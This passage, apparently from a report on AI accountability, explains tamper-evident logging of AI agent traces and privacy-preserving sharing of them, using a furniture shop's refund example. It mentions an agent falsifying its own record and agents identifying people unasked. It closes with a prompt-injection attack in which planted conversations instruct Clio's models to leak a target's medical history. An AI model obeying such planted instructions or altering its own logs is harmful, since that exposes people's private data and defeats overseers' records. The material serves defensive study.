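Here *D*(*j*) is entry number *j*, *Y*(*j*) is its hash and H is the hash function. In the refund trace, *Y*(6) covers the payment and *Y*(5). If someone changes £240 to £24, span 6 no longer matches *Y*(6). Recomputing *Y*(6) makes *Y*(7) wrong, and recomputing *Y*(7) makes *Y*(8) wrong, so a reader who noted the original *Y*(8) will discover the change.

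A reader who didn't won't find anything wrong, because the shop can recompute all three hashes almost instantly and hand over a valid chain. The shop can also delete the last few entries, since the shorter chain is still valid.

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) presents a small open-source Python library that keeps AI records in a hash chain. Pieces of code called emitters report events such as the start of a training run or a change to a live system's settings. Managers can add approvals and waivers to the same file with a separate command, giving the reason and the name of the person responsible. For requests to a live model, the library stores hashes of the request and the reply, the response time and, optionally, a short preview. A checking program replays the chain and reports the first mismatch.

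The design records the approvals that OpenTelemetry's conventions lack. In one of its imagined cases, a bank's chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage, and the bank can look up which version was live and who authorised it. The approvals cover datasets, models and deployments, so the shop would have to add an event type for individual refunds.

Ojewale and colleagues describe the overhead as modest but report no measurements. They also write that an auditor can replay the chain to confirm that nobody has altered or truncated it. This is true only if the auditor holds a hash from before the change, and the library does not send its hashes to anyone. They suggest signatures and outside timestamping for stronger versions, and at least the timestamping is essential against a dishonest operator.

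Schneier and Kelsey had a way to protect old entries from an intruder who takes over the logging machine. Their method uses a key that keeps changing:

1. The logging machine and a separate trusted machine begin with the same secret key, *A*(0).
2. For each entry, the logger encrypts the text, adds it to a hash chain and uses the current key to compute an authentication code. Nobody without that key can produce the right code.
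3. The logger hashes the key to get the next one, *A*(*j* + 1) = H(*A*(*j*)), and permanently destroys the old one.

Hashes cannot be run backwards. An intruder who takes over after the sixth entry finds *A*(7) but cannot work out *A*(6), and so cannot forge a code for an altered payment. The intruder can delete entries, but the trusted machine can compute every key from *A*(0) and will detect the gap the next time it receives the log.

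The trusted machine can also give a reader the keys to some entries and withhold the rest. Each entry's encryption key is computed partly from the entry's type, so a reader who requests the key to a private message by claiming it is a refund gets a key that does not work.

This property, which cryptographers call *forward security*, is little help against the operator, who could keep a copy of *A*(0) and rewrite the whole log. Kelsey later acknowledged that such logs "only work if the logging machine is honest when the logs are written" (email quoted in Travis H., 2006, *Interesting bit of a quote*).

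### Merkle trees and two kinds of proof

*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) assumes that the operator is untrustworthy from the start. In its design, the operator signs and publishes a new summary of the whole log every time it adds an entry, and outside auditors repeatedly ask the operator to prove that the summaries agree. The proofs must be short enough to check often, so the design uses a *Merkle tree*, which combines hashes in pairs until only one remains.

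For the refund trace, the shop hashes each of the eight spans, giving *h*(1) to *h*(8). It hashes these in pairs to get *h*(1–2), *h*(3–4), *h*(5–6) and *h*(7–8), then pairs those to get *h*(1–4) and *h*(5–8). The hash of the last two is the *root*. A signed root, together with the size of the log, is the log's *head*. (A real recorder would write the agent's own span last because it ends last, but the order in the earlier table keeps the example simple.)

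An *inclusion proof* shows that one record belongs to the log. To prove that span 6, the payment, belongs to the trace, the shop hands over the span and three hashes: *h*(5), *h*(7–8) and *h*(1–4). The reader then computes:

1. *h*(6), from the span itself
2. *h*(5–6) = H(*h*(5), *h*(6))
3. *h*(5–8) = H(*h*(5–6), *h*(7–8))
4. the root = H(*h*(1–4), *h*(5–8))

If the result matches the root in a head the reader already holds, the span is the one the shop logged. The reader does not need to see the other seven spans, including the customer's message.

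Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. At 10,000 complaints a day and eight spans each, the shop would produce 80 million spans in 1,000 days. Since 80 million lies between 2^26 and 2^27, a proof needs at most 27 hashes of 32 bytes, or 864 bytes. Crosby and Wallach tested a prototype on a log of the same size. Its proofs took about 3 KB, while a hash chain would need perhaps 800 MB to prove the same thing.

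A *consistency proof* shows that the operator has only added to the log. Suppose an auditor noted the head when the log held six spans and the root was H(*h*(1–4), *h*(5–6)). With all eight spans, the root is H(*h*(1–4), H(*h*(5–6), *h*(7–8))). The shop sends *h*(1–4), *h*(5–6) and *h*(7–8). The auditor checks that the first two combine to give the old root and that all three combine to give the new one. If the shop had since changed the £240, *h*(5–6) would be different, and no set of three hashes would produce both roots.

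These proofs deter tampering only if someone asks for them. As Crosby and Wallach point out, an operator who knows that nobody will check an entry can change it without being caught. Their design therefore relies on whoever submits an entry to pass the new head to auditors immediately, and on at least one auditor being honest.

### Different logs for different readers

A dishonest shop could keep two logs, one with a £240 refund and one with a £24 refund. If it gave the regulator the head of one and the customer's lawyer the head of the other, both would receive valid proofs. *RFC 9943* (2026), a standard from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), calls this *equivocation*, and engineers also call it a split view.

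The deception is hard to keep up. As Russ Cox explains in *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* (2019), a reader who has accepted a false head will expect every later head to be consistent with it, so the operator has to maintain the false log forever. If the two readers ever compare heads, they will have the shop's signatures on two contradictory logs, which the shop could excuse only by claiming that someone had broken into its systems.

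Readers who have never met are unlikely to compare heads, so a *witness* can do it for them. A witness is an outside computer that stores the last head it signed for each log and signs a new one only after checking a consistency proof. One honest witness is enough to show that a log has only grown. To rule out split views, a reader can require signatures from most of a known group. If at least eight of 15 witnesses must sign, any two sets of eight share at least one witness, so the shop could get two contradictory heads approved only if some witness signed both. If the minimum were ten, the shop would have to corrupt at least five witnesses.

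Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* describes a network of 15 such devices, each kept by a trusted custodian. One team, TrustFabric, operates them all, so they are less independent than 15 separately run witnesses would be. In April 2026, a page on Transparency.dev listed the team's test witnesses but said the team was still preparing a production one. Mih (2026) has proposed a standard that would suit the shop, in which companies run their own logs and send signed heads to outside witnesses.

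The best-known use of these ideas is Certificate Transparency. Websites prove their identity with certificates, issued by companies called certificate authorities. If a hacked or careless authority issues a false certificate for a bank's website, the bank may never find out. With Certificate Transparency, authorities submit certificates to public logs, which the bank can search for certificates it never requested. The system now covers billions of certificates, according to *Right to History* (2026). Browsers accept a log's signed promise to include a certificate. Filippo Valsorda notes that newer kinds of log require proof that the certificate has been included, and protect better against split views, in which a log shows different records to different people.

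Certificate logging is harder to copy for AI traces for two reasons. Anyone can read the certificate logs and look for bad entries, but the shop cannot publish its customers' conversations. Outsiders would see mostly hashes, which would let them detect a changed entry but not an improper refund. Certificate authorities also have a strong reason to log, because browsers such as Chrome may refuse certificates not recorded in a recognised log. An AI agent can usually act whether or not anyone logs the action. A payment service could create a similar incentive by refusing refunds that arrive without proof of logging.

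### Trusted timestamps and hardware attestation

A company can also pay a timestamping authority to vouch for when a record existed. The company sends only the record's hash, and the authority adds the time and signs both. If the shop had done this with the refund trace at 15:05, an investigator would know that nobody had written the trace six weeks later, after the complaint. But the shop could have obtained timestamps for two versions and kept whichever suited it better, and the authority, which only signs hashes, would have had no reason to notice that both described the same refund.

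*Hardware attestation* helps show whether the recording software was the approved version. A secure chip stores a hash of the software that the computer loaded and signs it with a key that should never leave the chip. An outside reader compares this hash with the one published for the approved recorder. If the shop had modified the recorder to skip certain refunds, the two hashes would not match.

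The signature is only as trustworthy as the chip, and the shop may keep the chip in its own building. Crosby and Wallach warn that security then depends on the hardware resisting an attacker with complete physical access. Renting the machine from a cloud company would reduce that risk, though the investigator would then have to trust the cloud company. Attestation can protect witnesses as well as recorders, and Transparency.dev's *Hardening Witnesses with Confidential Computing* (2025) covers its use for witnesses. Attestation need not be slow. *Right to History* cites an earlier design that built an append-only memory into a computer's trusted core with about 4 percent overhead.

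### SCITT, a standard for signed statements

The IETF's work on Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust (SCITT) generalises Certificate Transparency to signed statements about anything in a supply chain. Its authors had software mostly in mind, such as a vendor's list of the components in a program. If the shop used it for refunds, the process would go roughly like this:

1. The shop signs a statement about the trace. The statement can contain a hash instead of the trace itself, which keeps the conversation private.
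2. It sends the statement to a *transparency service*, a log that should have a separate owner.
3. The service checks the signature and its own entry rules, adds the statement to its log and returns a *receipt*, a signed proof of inclusion.
4. An investigator checks the trace against the statement and the receipt, without having to contact the service.

The sample receipt in *RFC 9943* is for a log of eight entries and contains three hashes, like the proof for the refund. The standard advises readers not to accept a signed statement without a receipt from a service they trust. A regulator could adopt the same policy for traces and require receipts dated close to the events.

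The core of SCITT is now an official standard. The IETF published the architecture in June 2026, and *RFC 9942*, by Steele, Birkholz and colleagues, defines the format for receipts. The specification for how programs communicate with a transparency service had been approved and was with the editors in late November 2026, according to the working group's page, IETF's *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)*.

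The page lists 39 related documents, and more than a dozen have titles about AI agents. One would link records of agents' actions to OpenTelemetry. Another, from 18 November, proposes recording the authority and approval for each action, and its outcome. These are proposals from individuals, and the working group has adopted none of them. Anyone choosing a format for agents today would have to pick one of several incompatible drafts, and that draft may never be adopted.

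### What tamper evidence costs

*AuditWeave* (2026) measured a hash chain for AI workflows. Recording an event took 93 times as long as adding it to a plain list in memory, mainly because adding to a list is so fast. The software still handled about 44,600 events a second on one processor core. That is about 22 microseconds per event, while a call to a model typically takes tens to hundreds of milliseconds. At that speed, recording the shop's 80,000 spans a day would take less than two seconds.

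Signing takes more computation than hashing. Crosby and Wallach's prototype, running on one core of a 2009 computer, processed 1,750 events a second when it did the signing itself and 10,500 when the signing was done elsewhere. At the slower rate, it would process the shop's daily spans in 46 seconds.

A company can reduce the overhead further by signing entries in batches. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) groups agents' actions into Merkle trees and places evidence of them on a blockchain, a public ledger shared among many computers. It targets less than a millisecond per event and runs the blockchain step separately to avoid delaying the agent. *NovaFabric* (2026) signs the record of a whole agent session, adds a trusted timestamp and keeps a separate Merkle log for each customer. It uses established signing methods, but notes that the supply-chain tools they come from are designed for sequential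 steps and poorly suited to agents' branching work.

Processing time is therefore a weak reason for an ordinary business not to make its records tamper-evident. Finding independent witnesses, protecting keys and getting someone to check the proofs are probably harder, and none of these benchmarks measured them.

### What existing rules require

Record-keeping rules are much older than AI agents. Crosby and Wallach report over 10,000 US regulations on storing and managing data. Two of the most relevant apply to finance and medicine, and the EU AI Act is the obvious law to compare them with.

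| Rule | Who must comply | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| SEC Rule 17a-4 | US securities brokers and dealers | Electronic storage that nobody can rewrite or erase, or a time-stamped audit trail of every change and deletion from which the firm can recreate the original |
| 21 CFR Part 11 | Drug makers and others that keep electronic records under US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rules | Secure, computer-generated, time-stamped audit trails of actions that create, modify or delete records; changes must not hide earlier information |
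| EU AI Act, Article 12 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Systems that can log events automatically; the article does not mention tampering |

Until 2022, Rule 17a-4 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) required brokers to keep electronic records in an unerasable format. In principle, this format is close to tamper-proof, but an insider with full access to the machine can defeat products that enforce it only in software on ordinary disks. The 2022 amendment added an audit-trail option, which allows changes as long as the firm records them.

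Neither US rule requires a firm to use hash chains or send anything to a witness, though Part 11 mentions digital signatures as a possible extra safeguard where the people responsible for the records do not control access to the system. The regulators depend mainly on the firm's own controls, backed by inspections and penalties. That may work well for a brokerage that expects regular visits from the SEC. No such regulator reads the furniture shop's traces, so cryptographic evidence would add more there.

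Both rules require the firm to preserve the earlier information, which a Merkle tree cannot do. If someone changes a £240 refund to £24 in the record, a hash can prove that the record changed, but nobody can use it to recover the original figure. An investigator needs both the original and the evidence of change. A sensible rule for AI traces would therefore require firms to retain the content and send a tree head to an outsider soon after each event.

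### False entries and the agent's reach

An unaltered log can still contain false statements or omit events. The shop's traces list "openai" as the provider of a model that another company hosts, and a Merkle tree would preserve that error. According to *RFC 9943*, registering a statement proves only that its issuer produced it, and issuers can submit some statements and withhold others. *Agent Flight Recorder* lists completeness as a non-goal because it can protect only the events that reach it.

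The same limit applies when an agent falsifies its own record. If the agent can change a tool's result before the recorder hashes it, the false result will still pass the chain's checks. The recorder therefore has to run where the agent cannot reach it, with its own login credentials and keys. It should also capture each command as the computer runs it, rather than rely on the agent's report. *Right to History* puts this recording in the operating system, beneath the agent. The refund trace has a simpler safeguard, because the payment service records span 7 on its own machines.

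How often the shop sends its heads to an outsider also matters. Schneier and Kelsey recommended matching the interval to how often the operator expects a takeover. If one might happen every minute, the machine should send its entries out at least once or twice a minute. At the shop's average rate, sending a head every hour leaves up to about 3,300 spans exposed, while sending one every minute leaves up to about 56. A capable agent could still do a lot in that minute, but it could no longer rewrite last week's records.

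### Deleting content from an append-only log

Under EU data protection law, people can often require a company to erase their personal data, unless the company must keep the data by law or needs it for a legal claim. An append-only log cannot drop an entry without breaking its proofs. The usual solution is to put only hashes in the log and store the text elsewhere. When a customer asks for erasure, the shop deletes the conversation and leaves its hash, and every other proof still works.

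Critics object that the hash may itself be personal data. European data protection regulators have generally treated hashed data as disguised rather than anonymous. A short record is easy to recover from its hash by guessing. If a span contains only an order number and an amount, with a million possible order numbers and 50,000 possible amounts up to £500, there are 50 billion combinations. A graphics card that computes several billion hashes a second would try them all in under a minute and find the match.

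The shop can prevent guessing by adding a long random number to each record before hashing it, then deleting the number along with the text. But if the hosting company still has a copy of the conversation, nobody can then show that it matches the log. The shop could give the customer the random number when the conversation ends. The customer could later prove what the log had contained, and a stranger with only the hash still couldn't guess the text.

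The shop could still use erasure as cover for deleting records that embarrass it. Crosby and Wallach's design includes a partial check against this, called *safe deletion*. Every entry has labels, and each branch of the tree has a summary of the labels beneath it, which the branch's hash also covers. Suppose the shop's policy is to delete conversations after 90 days unless they led to a refund over £100. When it deletes a branch, it keeps the top hash and the summary, so an auditor can confirm that no deleted entry was labelled "over £100". The auditor still has to trust the labels. If the software had recorded the £240 refund as £24, the shop could delete that conversation with the rest and pass the check.

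## Sharing individual records without exposing people

A hash can show that the trace of the £240 refund is unaltered without revealing its contents. But investigators and most researchers also have to read the trace, including messages the customer sent only to the furniture shop.

### What a trace can disclose

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and divorces. They paste in documents that name other people, such as a medical letter or a colleague's appraisal, and those people may never find out. They also type things they shouldn't share. The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, a guide to its rules on sharing Google's search records, lists street addresses, passwords and bank account numbers among the rare terms Google must filter out of people's searches. Chatbot messages can be much longer than searches, so they can contain far more private information.

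An agent can add information to a trace that the user never typed. To answer one complaint, refund-helper might open the customer's file and copy a home address and two years of purchases into the trace. *Redacting Personal Data* (2026) points out that somebody has to protect each copy and eventually delete it. The trace can also expose the shop, because it contains the system instructions, the refund policy and perhaps some code. A fraudster who read that refunds up to £100 need no approval would keep claims within that limit.

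A company can delete the column of names from a table and be fairly sure the names are gone, but any sentence in free text might identify someone. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) gives the example of a person's role mentioned together with a project and how long it lasted. Even without a name or ID number, only one person may fit all three details.

### Redacting the refund trace

Redaction tools search text for personal details and mask them. The simplest look for fixed patterns, such as the format of an email address. Others, such as Microsoft's Presidio, also use a language-processing model to recognise previously unseen names.

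Suppose the customer's message in the refund trace read: "I'm Ruth Okafor, order 48213. The £240 chair has a cracked leg. I bought it for after my hip operation, and I'm judging the roses at the county show on Saturday. Your manager Dan has already agreed a refund." The shop could mask the details or replace them with *pseudonyms*, codes that stay the same wherever the same person or order appears.

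| Detail | After redaction | With pseudonyms | What a reader can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth Okafor | [NAME] | Customer 7 | With the code, find her other complaints |
| Order 48213 | [NUMBER] | Order 31 | With the code, follow the order through the trace, but not match it to the payment service's list |
| Dan | [NAME] | Employee 4 | With the code, look for his approvals elsewhere in the records |
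| £240 | Kept, unless the tool mistakes it for personal data | Kept | See that the refund was over the limit |
| Hip operation, rose judging | Kept | Kept | Possibly work out who she is |

Redaction has removed the name of the only witness who could say whether anyone approved the refund, but has left in a fact about the customer's health and a clue that anyone with the show's programme could use to identify her.

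If the tool also masked the £240, nobody could tell that the refund broke the rule. Numbers are known to be hard to redact correctly. *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026) examined wrong redactions in 1,000 transcripts of maths lessons, where a number may be part of the lesson or part of somebody's personal details. The researchers could not see the original transcripts, so they had a language model infer from the context what each mask had covered. Such inferences may be good enough for building a test dataset, but an investigator could hardly base a finding on them.

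Recent tests suggest that no redaction tool is close to reliable. *RedactionBench* (2026) tested many tools on 200 documents. The best were leading language models with extra software tools, which had an average score of 0.71. The score reflects needless masking as well as missed details, so this does not mean that they missed 29 percent. *RedacBench* (2026) used emails and student essays and found that even the strongest models struggled to remove everything sensitive while keeping the text useful. It warns against fully automatic redaction in medicine, law and finance.

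### Pseudonyms and the AOL release

Replacing names with pseudonyms preserves more evidence than deleting the names. If Customer 7 also claimed in March that a manager had approved a refund for a table, a reader can tell that the same customer made both complaints. The shop keeps the key that links codes to names, so it can tell an investigator who Employee 4 is.

The same continuity makes pseudonyms risky. In August 2006 the internet company AOL published about 20 million searches by roughly 650,000 people, with a number in place of each username. Within days, *New York Times* reporters identified user 4417749 as a 62-year-old widow in Lilburn, Georgia. She had searched for landscapers in Lilburn and for several people who shared her surname. She had also made many searches about illnesses, which she said were for friends. AOL took the file down, but others had already copied it.

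She was identified because the number linked her searches. No single search would have been enough. "Customer 7" would likewise link every complaint Ruth Okafor ever sent. The shop could prevent this by issuing new codes for each trace, but that would also hide the complaint in March. A reasonable compromise is to issue new codes for each study or investigation, so that two outside readers cannot combine their files. The codes should be random numbers rather than hashes that someone could guess.

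### Re-identifying people with language models

The AOL case took skilled reporters, but a language model that can search the web can now do similar work. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, collected the posts of 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. They had a model summarise each person's posts, removed names, handles and other direct identifiers, and asked an AI agent to identify the person. It correctly named 226 of them, or 67 percent, and named the wrong person 25 times. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

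These people were easier to find than most because they had never tried to hide. A better comparison for AI traces is a set of 1,250 interviews about work that Anthropic conducted with an AI interviewer and published with identifying details removed. Lermen and colleagues tested the agent on interviews with 33 scientists who had talked about their past research, and judged that it had correctly identified nine. Wen and Li went through all 1,250 interviews and found 43 matches, or 3.4 percent, that survived several rounds of checking. Neither team could be certain of its matches, since nobody outside Anthropic has the real names. Complaints about chairs probably reveal less than interviews about work, but if even 1 percent of the shop's 10,000 daily complaints could be traced to their writers, that would expose 100 people a day.

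Wen and Li measured how well redaction works using people whose identities they knew. They generated 822 synthetic interviews from facts that real people had published about themselves, and removed the names. They then tested several defences against 12 model set-ups, using 143 interviews in which at least one AI model had identified the person. With no protection beyond the removal of names, the set-ups identified 75.1 percent of the people on average.

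| Defence | Average share identified | Effect on the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Masking names, places and similar items with Presidio | 62.0% | Small; it changed 0.42% of characters |
| Masking phrases that earlier attacks had exploited | 35.1% | Larger; it changed 2.64% of characters |
| Replacing true details with plausible false ones | 34.2% | Makes the record untrue |
| Telling the model not to identify anyone | 21.6% | None |

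After Presidio masking, at least one set-up could still identify 85.3 percent of the people. Everyone in the test had a public profile online, so the figure would be lower for ordinary customers. The test is still useful for comparing defences, and standard redaction did worst.

The instruction to respect privacy worked best on average, but it only helps if the reader chooses to give it. Even then, in 37 percent of the answers that withheld the name, the model had already come across it while searching. Honest readers could also expose people by accident, because outsiders increasingly have AI agents read transcripts for them, as the Hugging Face investigators did. An agent with web access could look up a customer without being asked, and its search terms would reveal the file's contents to a search company. Cutting off web access helps, but three of the models named between 15 and 28 percent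 of the 822 people from memory alone.

### k-anonymity

A table protects people better if it is *k-anonymous*, meaning that every person in it shares their combination of identifying details with at least *k* − 1 others. With *k* = 1,000, a reader who knows Ruth Okafor's region, device and language cannot narrow the search for her record to fewer than 1,000 people. The usual method is to make details vaguer, such as by replacing a postcode with a county, and then delete whatever still stands out.

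The guarantee covers only the details somebody thought to include in the combination. It also fails when everyone in a group has the same secret. If all 1,000 people had complained about a hospital bed, a reader who knew a neighbour was among them would learn something about the neighbour's health.

The European Commission's July 2026 decision on Google's search records shows how this works with text. Google must share anonymised records with rival search engines, and the Commission set the minimum group at 1,000 users with the same location, device type and language. Grouping users this way doesn't remove identifying details from the searches themselves, so Google must also split up people's search histories and discard risky searches. PPC Land's *Searches with words used by under 50 people won't reach Google rivals* describes the rules, based on an account by Damien Desfontaines, a privacy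 engineer who helped the Commission design the method. Google must delete any search containing a word that fewer than 50 people used in the past year. It must also delete the longest 5 percent of searches in each language, which in English means those over roughly 50 to 75 characters.

Google said its staff had re-identified users in under two hours from data processed under an earlier version of the rules. Desfontaines, who was advising the other side, replied that Google had ignored the contracts and audits that bind recipients and had put in more effort than any real recipient would. The Commission still made the final rules stricter.

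These methods would leave little of an AI trace. Ruth Okafor's message is about 200 characters and contains an order number that nobody else has used, so either rule would delete it. Splitting the records into separate pieces would also destroy the links between spans, which make a trace useful. k-anonymity is still useful for a table made from traces, with columns such as week, region, refund size and whether anyone approved the refund.

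### Synthetic records

A company could also generate artificial traces that resemble its real ones, but these don't automatically protect people's identities. Wen and Li's 822 interviews were synthetic, and the best models still identified nearly half of the people behind them. Those interviews were designed to contain real people's details, but a generator that copied unusual customers too closely could expose them by accident.

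Synthetic traces are good for writing and testing software before anyone uses the real data. They cannot show what happened to a particular sum of £240, and a researcher who used them to study rare failures would learn only about what the generator reproduced.

### Letting readers send questions to the data

A company can let outside researchers analyze its records without seeing them. The nonprofit OpenMined makes free software for this, called PySyft. A researcher writes a program and explains its purpose. The company reads both and, if it approves, runs the program on the real records and returns the result.

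The fullest trial so far came from the Christchurch Call, a group of governments, companies and civil society organisations that formed after the 2019 terrorist attack in New Zealand to reduce extremist content online. In 2023 its researchers used PySyft to study how two companies' algorithms recommend content:

- *Dailymotion*, a French video site, put data on a secure server about its videos and how strongly its algorithm recommended each one. It gave the researchers mock data for developing their code. They asked whether the algorithm favoured sexually suggestive videos and found that it did not do so disproportionately, according to Beers and Toner (2025), in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*.
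- *LinkedIn* opened about 70 million rows to queries, each recording the post at the top of a user's feed in one session. As OpenDP, the project behind the privacy software, explains, LinkedIn also required the researchers to add noise to their results.

The researchers could also compare LinkedIn and Dailymotion without needing a copy of their private data. OpenMined's *New Research Shows Promise for Safe, Secure & Private Auditing* reports that the top 10 percent of Dailymotion's videos received 75 percent of the recommendations, whereas LinkedIn spread its recommendations more evenly.

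Government AI institutes have used the software to test models. In 2024 the UK's AISI and Anthropic tried it with a *secure enclave*, a sealed part of a computer that can prove which program it ran. This setup could hide AISI's test questions from Anthropic and Anthropic's model from AISI. The trial took under two hours and used public stand-ins for both, the old model GPT-2 and a published set of biology questions. Google DeepMind later let Singapore's AI safety institute and AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, test its proprietary model Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite this way with unpublished prompts, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

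None of these projects involved an AI agent's records, but the method should work for them too. A researcher could send the shop a program that finds every refund over £100 and uses a language model inside the secure environment to label whether the customer claimed to have approval. The researcher would get back only a few numbers. The shop would have to read the program carefully, since one that returned "the message attached to order 48213" would expose what that customer wrote.

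This approach has two weaknesses. First, Beers and Toner note that in every deployment so far, the owner could refuse any question. They suggest legislation to compel companies to accept important ones. Second, the owner supplies the data and could leave out embarrassing records. The previous section's Merkle trees would help with such omissions, because before running anything, the environment could check the records against a tree head held by an outside witness.

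### EDPS v SRB and what it means for sharing logs

In Europe, the company and the reader also need to know whether the records still count as personal data after the names are removed. If they do, the reader has duties under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), including having a legal basis for using the records.

The leading case began when the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency for failing banks, asked a failed Spanish bank's former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should receive compensation. The SRB passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte under pseudonyms. Several people complained that the SRB had not told them it would do this, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) agreed.

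The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) ruled in September 2025. The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), a press summary, sets out three conclusions:

1. A person's opinion is by its nature information about that person. Ruth Okafor's complaint would presumably qualify.
2. Pseudonymised data are not personal for everyone in all cases. They may not be personal for a recipient who cannot tell whom they concern.
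3. The duty to tell people who will receive their data depends on what the original holder knew when it collected them. The SRB could identify the commenters, so it had to tell them about Deloitte, whatever Deloitte could see.

The second conclusion holds only if Deloitte can neither undo the pseudonyms nor identify people by other means, such as comparing the comments with other information (Data Protection Report's *Pseudonymised data could fall outside data protection law* (2025) discusses the passage). The Court did not decide whether Deloitte met this condition, and sent the case back to the lower court.

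The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, has since drafted *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). Under the draft, a research institute that receives coded hospital records and sets its own research questions should judge whether it could itself identify the patients. An analyst working on the hospital's behalf must treat the records as personal data, because the hospital can identify the patients.

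A university studying the shop's traces would be in a position like the research institute's, but the ruling probably helps it only a little with free text. The traces are personal data for the university if it has means of identifying customers that it is "reasonably likely" to use, and an attempt at identification now costs a few dollars. The EDPB expects AI agents to lower that cost further. It also says that a contract forbidding re-identification is not equivalent to a legal ban and can only supplement technical protection. If even one customer is identifiable, the university must treat the whole file as personal data unless it can separate that customer's records from the rest.

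In February 2026, France's highest administrative court held that coded records from doctors and pharmacies were still personal data, partly because they contained ages, illnesses and exact dates. *Cracking the Anonymisation Test* (Stalla-Bourdillon, 2026) describes the case and argues that claims to have anonymised chatbot prompts by removing a few identifiers deserve scrutiny.

It is therefore safest to assume that conversation logs remain personal data for whoever receives them. Sharing them can still be legal, but the university needs a legal basis and proper security, and the shop should tell customers, when it collects their messages, that researchers may receive them. Adding pseudonyms later does not make up for failing to tell them.

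### What to give an investigator and what to give a researcher

An investigator needs the refund trace nearly whole, including the amounts, the times and the exact words about Dan. The best protection is to limit how many traces leave the shop and who reads them. The shop could replace people's names with pseudonyms in the few traces that matter, and the investigator could read them in a secure environment without web access. When a pseudonym hinders the investigation, as "Employee 4" soon would, the investigator can ask for that one name. The shop can remove passwords before sharing the traces, since it is usually enough to know that the agent had one. Heavy redaction should wait until the investigator publishes.

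Remote queries are usually better for a researcher, because they can cover every trace the shop holds and the researcher rarely needs to know who anyone is. A k-anonymous table would be enough for simple questions about refunds and regions.

However, someone still has to read some of the conversations to check that the language model labelled them correctly. The researcher could read a random sample of a few hundred, with names masked, in the same secure environment. If the error rate were 10 percent, the researcher could estimate it to within about three or four percentage points from 300 conversations. This would expose 300 customers, out of the 3.65 million complaints the shop handles in a year, to one or two people who cannot take copies.

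## Sharing only totals and differential privacy

Someone has to read a few hundred of the furniture shop's conversations to check a language model's labels. For many other purposes, no conversation needs to leave the company. For example, a regulator who wants to know how often agents pay refunds without approval may need only one number from each shop. But outsiders can sometimes use totals to learn about one person, and the methods that reliably prevent this also hide rare events.

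### How Clio summarises conversations

Anthropic built Clio to find out what people use its Claude models for without having staff read their conversations. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe roughly five steps:

1. *Extract facets.* A small model answers set questions about each conversation, such as what the user wanted, and leaves out names and other identifying details.
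2. *Cluster.* Software turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then groups the answers whose numbers are close together.
3. *Drop small groups.* Clio discards any group with too few conversations or too few accounts.
4. *Summarise.* A larger model reads a sample of the answers in each group and writes a title and a short description, again without private details.
5. *Audit.* A model rates each description for privacy, and Clio removes those with low ratings.

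If the company that hosts the shop's model ran such a system, it might summarize Ruth Okafor's complaint as "the customer wanted a refund for a damaged chair". An analyst would see only the name and size of a group, such as "Request refunds for damaged furniture". At 2024 prices, processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

To test Clio's accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 synthetic conversations on 20 known topics. Clio matched 94 percent of them to the right topic, compared with 5 percent for random guessing. On a second set about harmful topics, such as making illegal drugs, it matched 84 percent correctly. Staff also compared 200 real conversations with their summaries and judged 96 percent of the summaries accurate.

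To test privacy, the team ran the auditing model on 5,000 real conversations. About 10 percent of the raw conversations contained details that could identify a person or a small group. That share fell to 1.5 percent after the first summary, and the model detected no such details in the final descriptions. The model had scored 98 percent on a set of test examples, which did not include deliberate attacks.

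### Letting outsiders choose the questions

Clio is now called Anthropic Insights. In 2026 Anthropic let groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR design their own studies with it, each covering roughly 250,000 conversations. The researchers wrote the questions, and Anthropic ran them and returned only descriptions and counts. The Stanford group found that in over half of the conversations, people delegated consequential work, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. Anthropic could review the results for privacy, safety, confidential information and accuracy, but otherwise had no say in what the researchers published.

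Mistakes were hard to catch because nobody could read the conversations behind the counts. The researchers first tried their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, but some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on Claude's traffic. Anthropic withheld all the answers to one of the Oxford group's questions because it strongly suspected that the wording had misled the model.

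Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that Claude will find a fault in every conversation if the question requires it to. It advises researchers to measure how common a harm is with fixed categories rather than Clio's open-ended groups. It adds that the accuracy figures from 2024 apply to the topics of conversations. Anthropic had not validated judgments about how the model behaved, which a regulator would mostly want.

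### Why a minimum group size is not a guarantee

Clio's minimum group size works like k-anonymity and has a similar weakness, because readers can combine totals. Suppose the shop reports that 1,204 customers mentioned an operation in their complaints, and that 1,203 of them live outside a certain village. Both groups are large, but subtracting one total from the other shows that one customer in the village mentioned an operation. If Ruth Okafor is the shop's only customer there, her neighbours can work out that it was her.

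Anthropic acknowledges a related problem, which is that readers can sometimes infer a count that Clio suppresses. If a group of 100 conversations is 70 percent "low" frustration and 29 percent "medium", the last conversation must be "high". Anthropic treats this as a privacy harm only if it exposes something about an identifiable person or organisation.

An attacker can also fill a group with fake conversations. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, demonstrated this on their own copy of Clio, using synthetic medical conversations as targets:

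1. The attacker knows the target's age, gender and one symptom, and wants to learn of a disease in the target's medical history.
2. The attacker sends the chatbot 49 conversations that mention the same details, one fewer than the minimum group size of 50. Hidden instructions tell Clio's models to copy the text unchanged and to include any medical history in the group's description.
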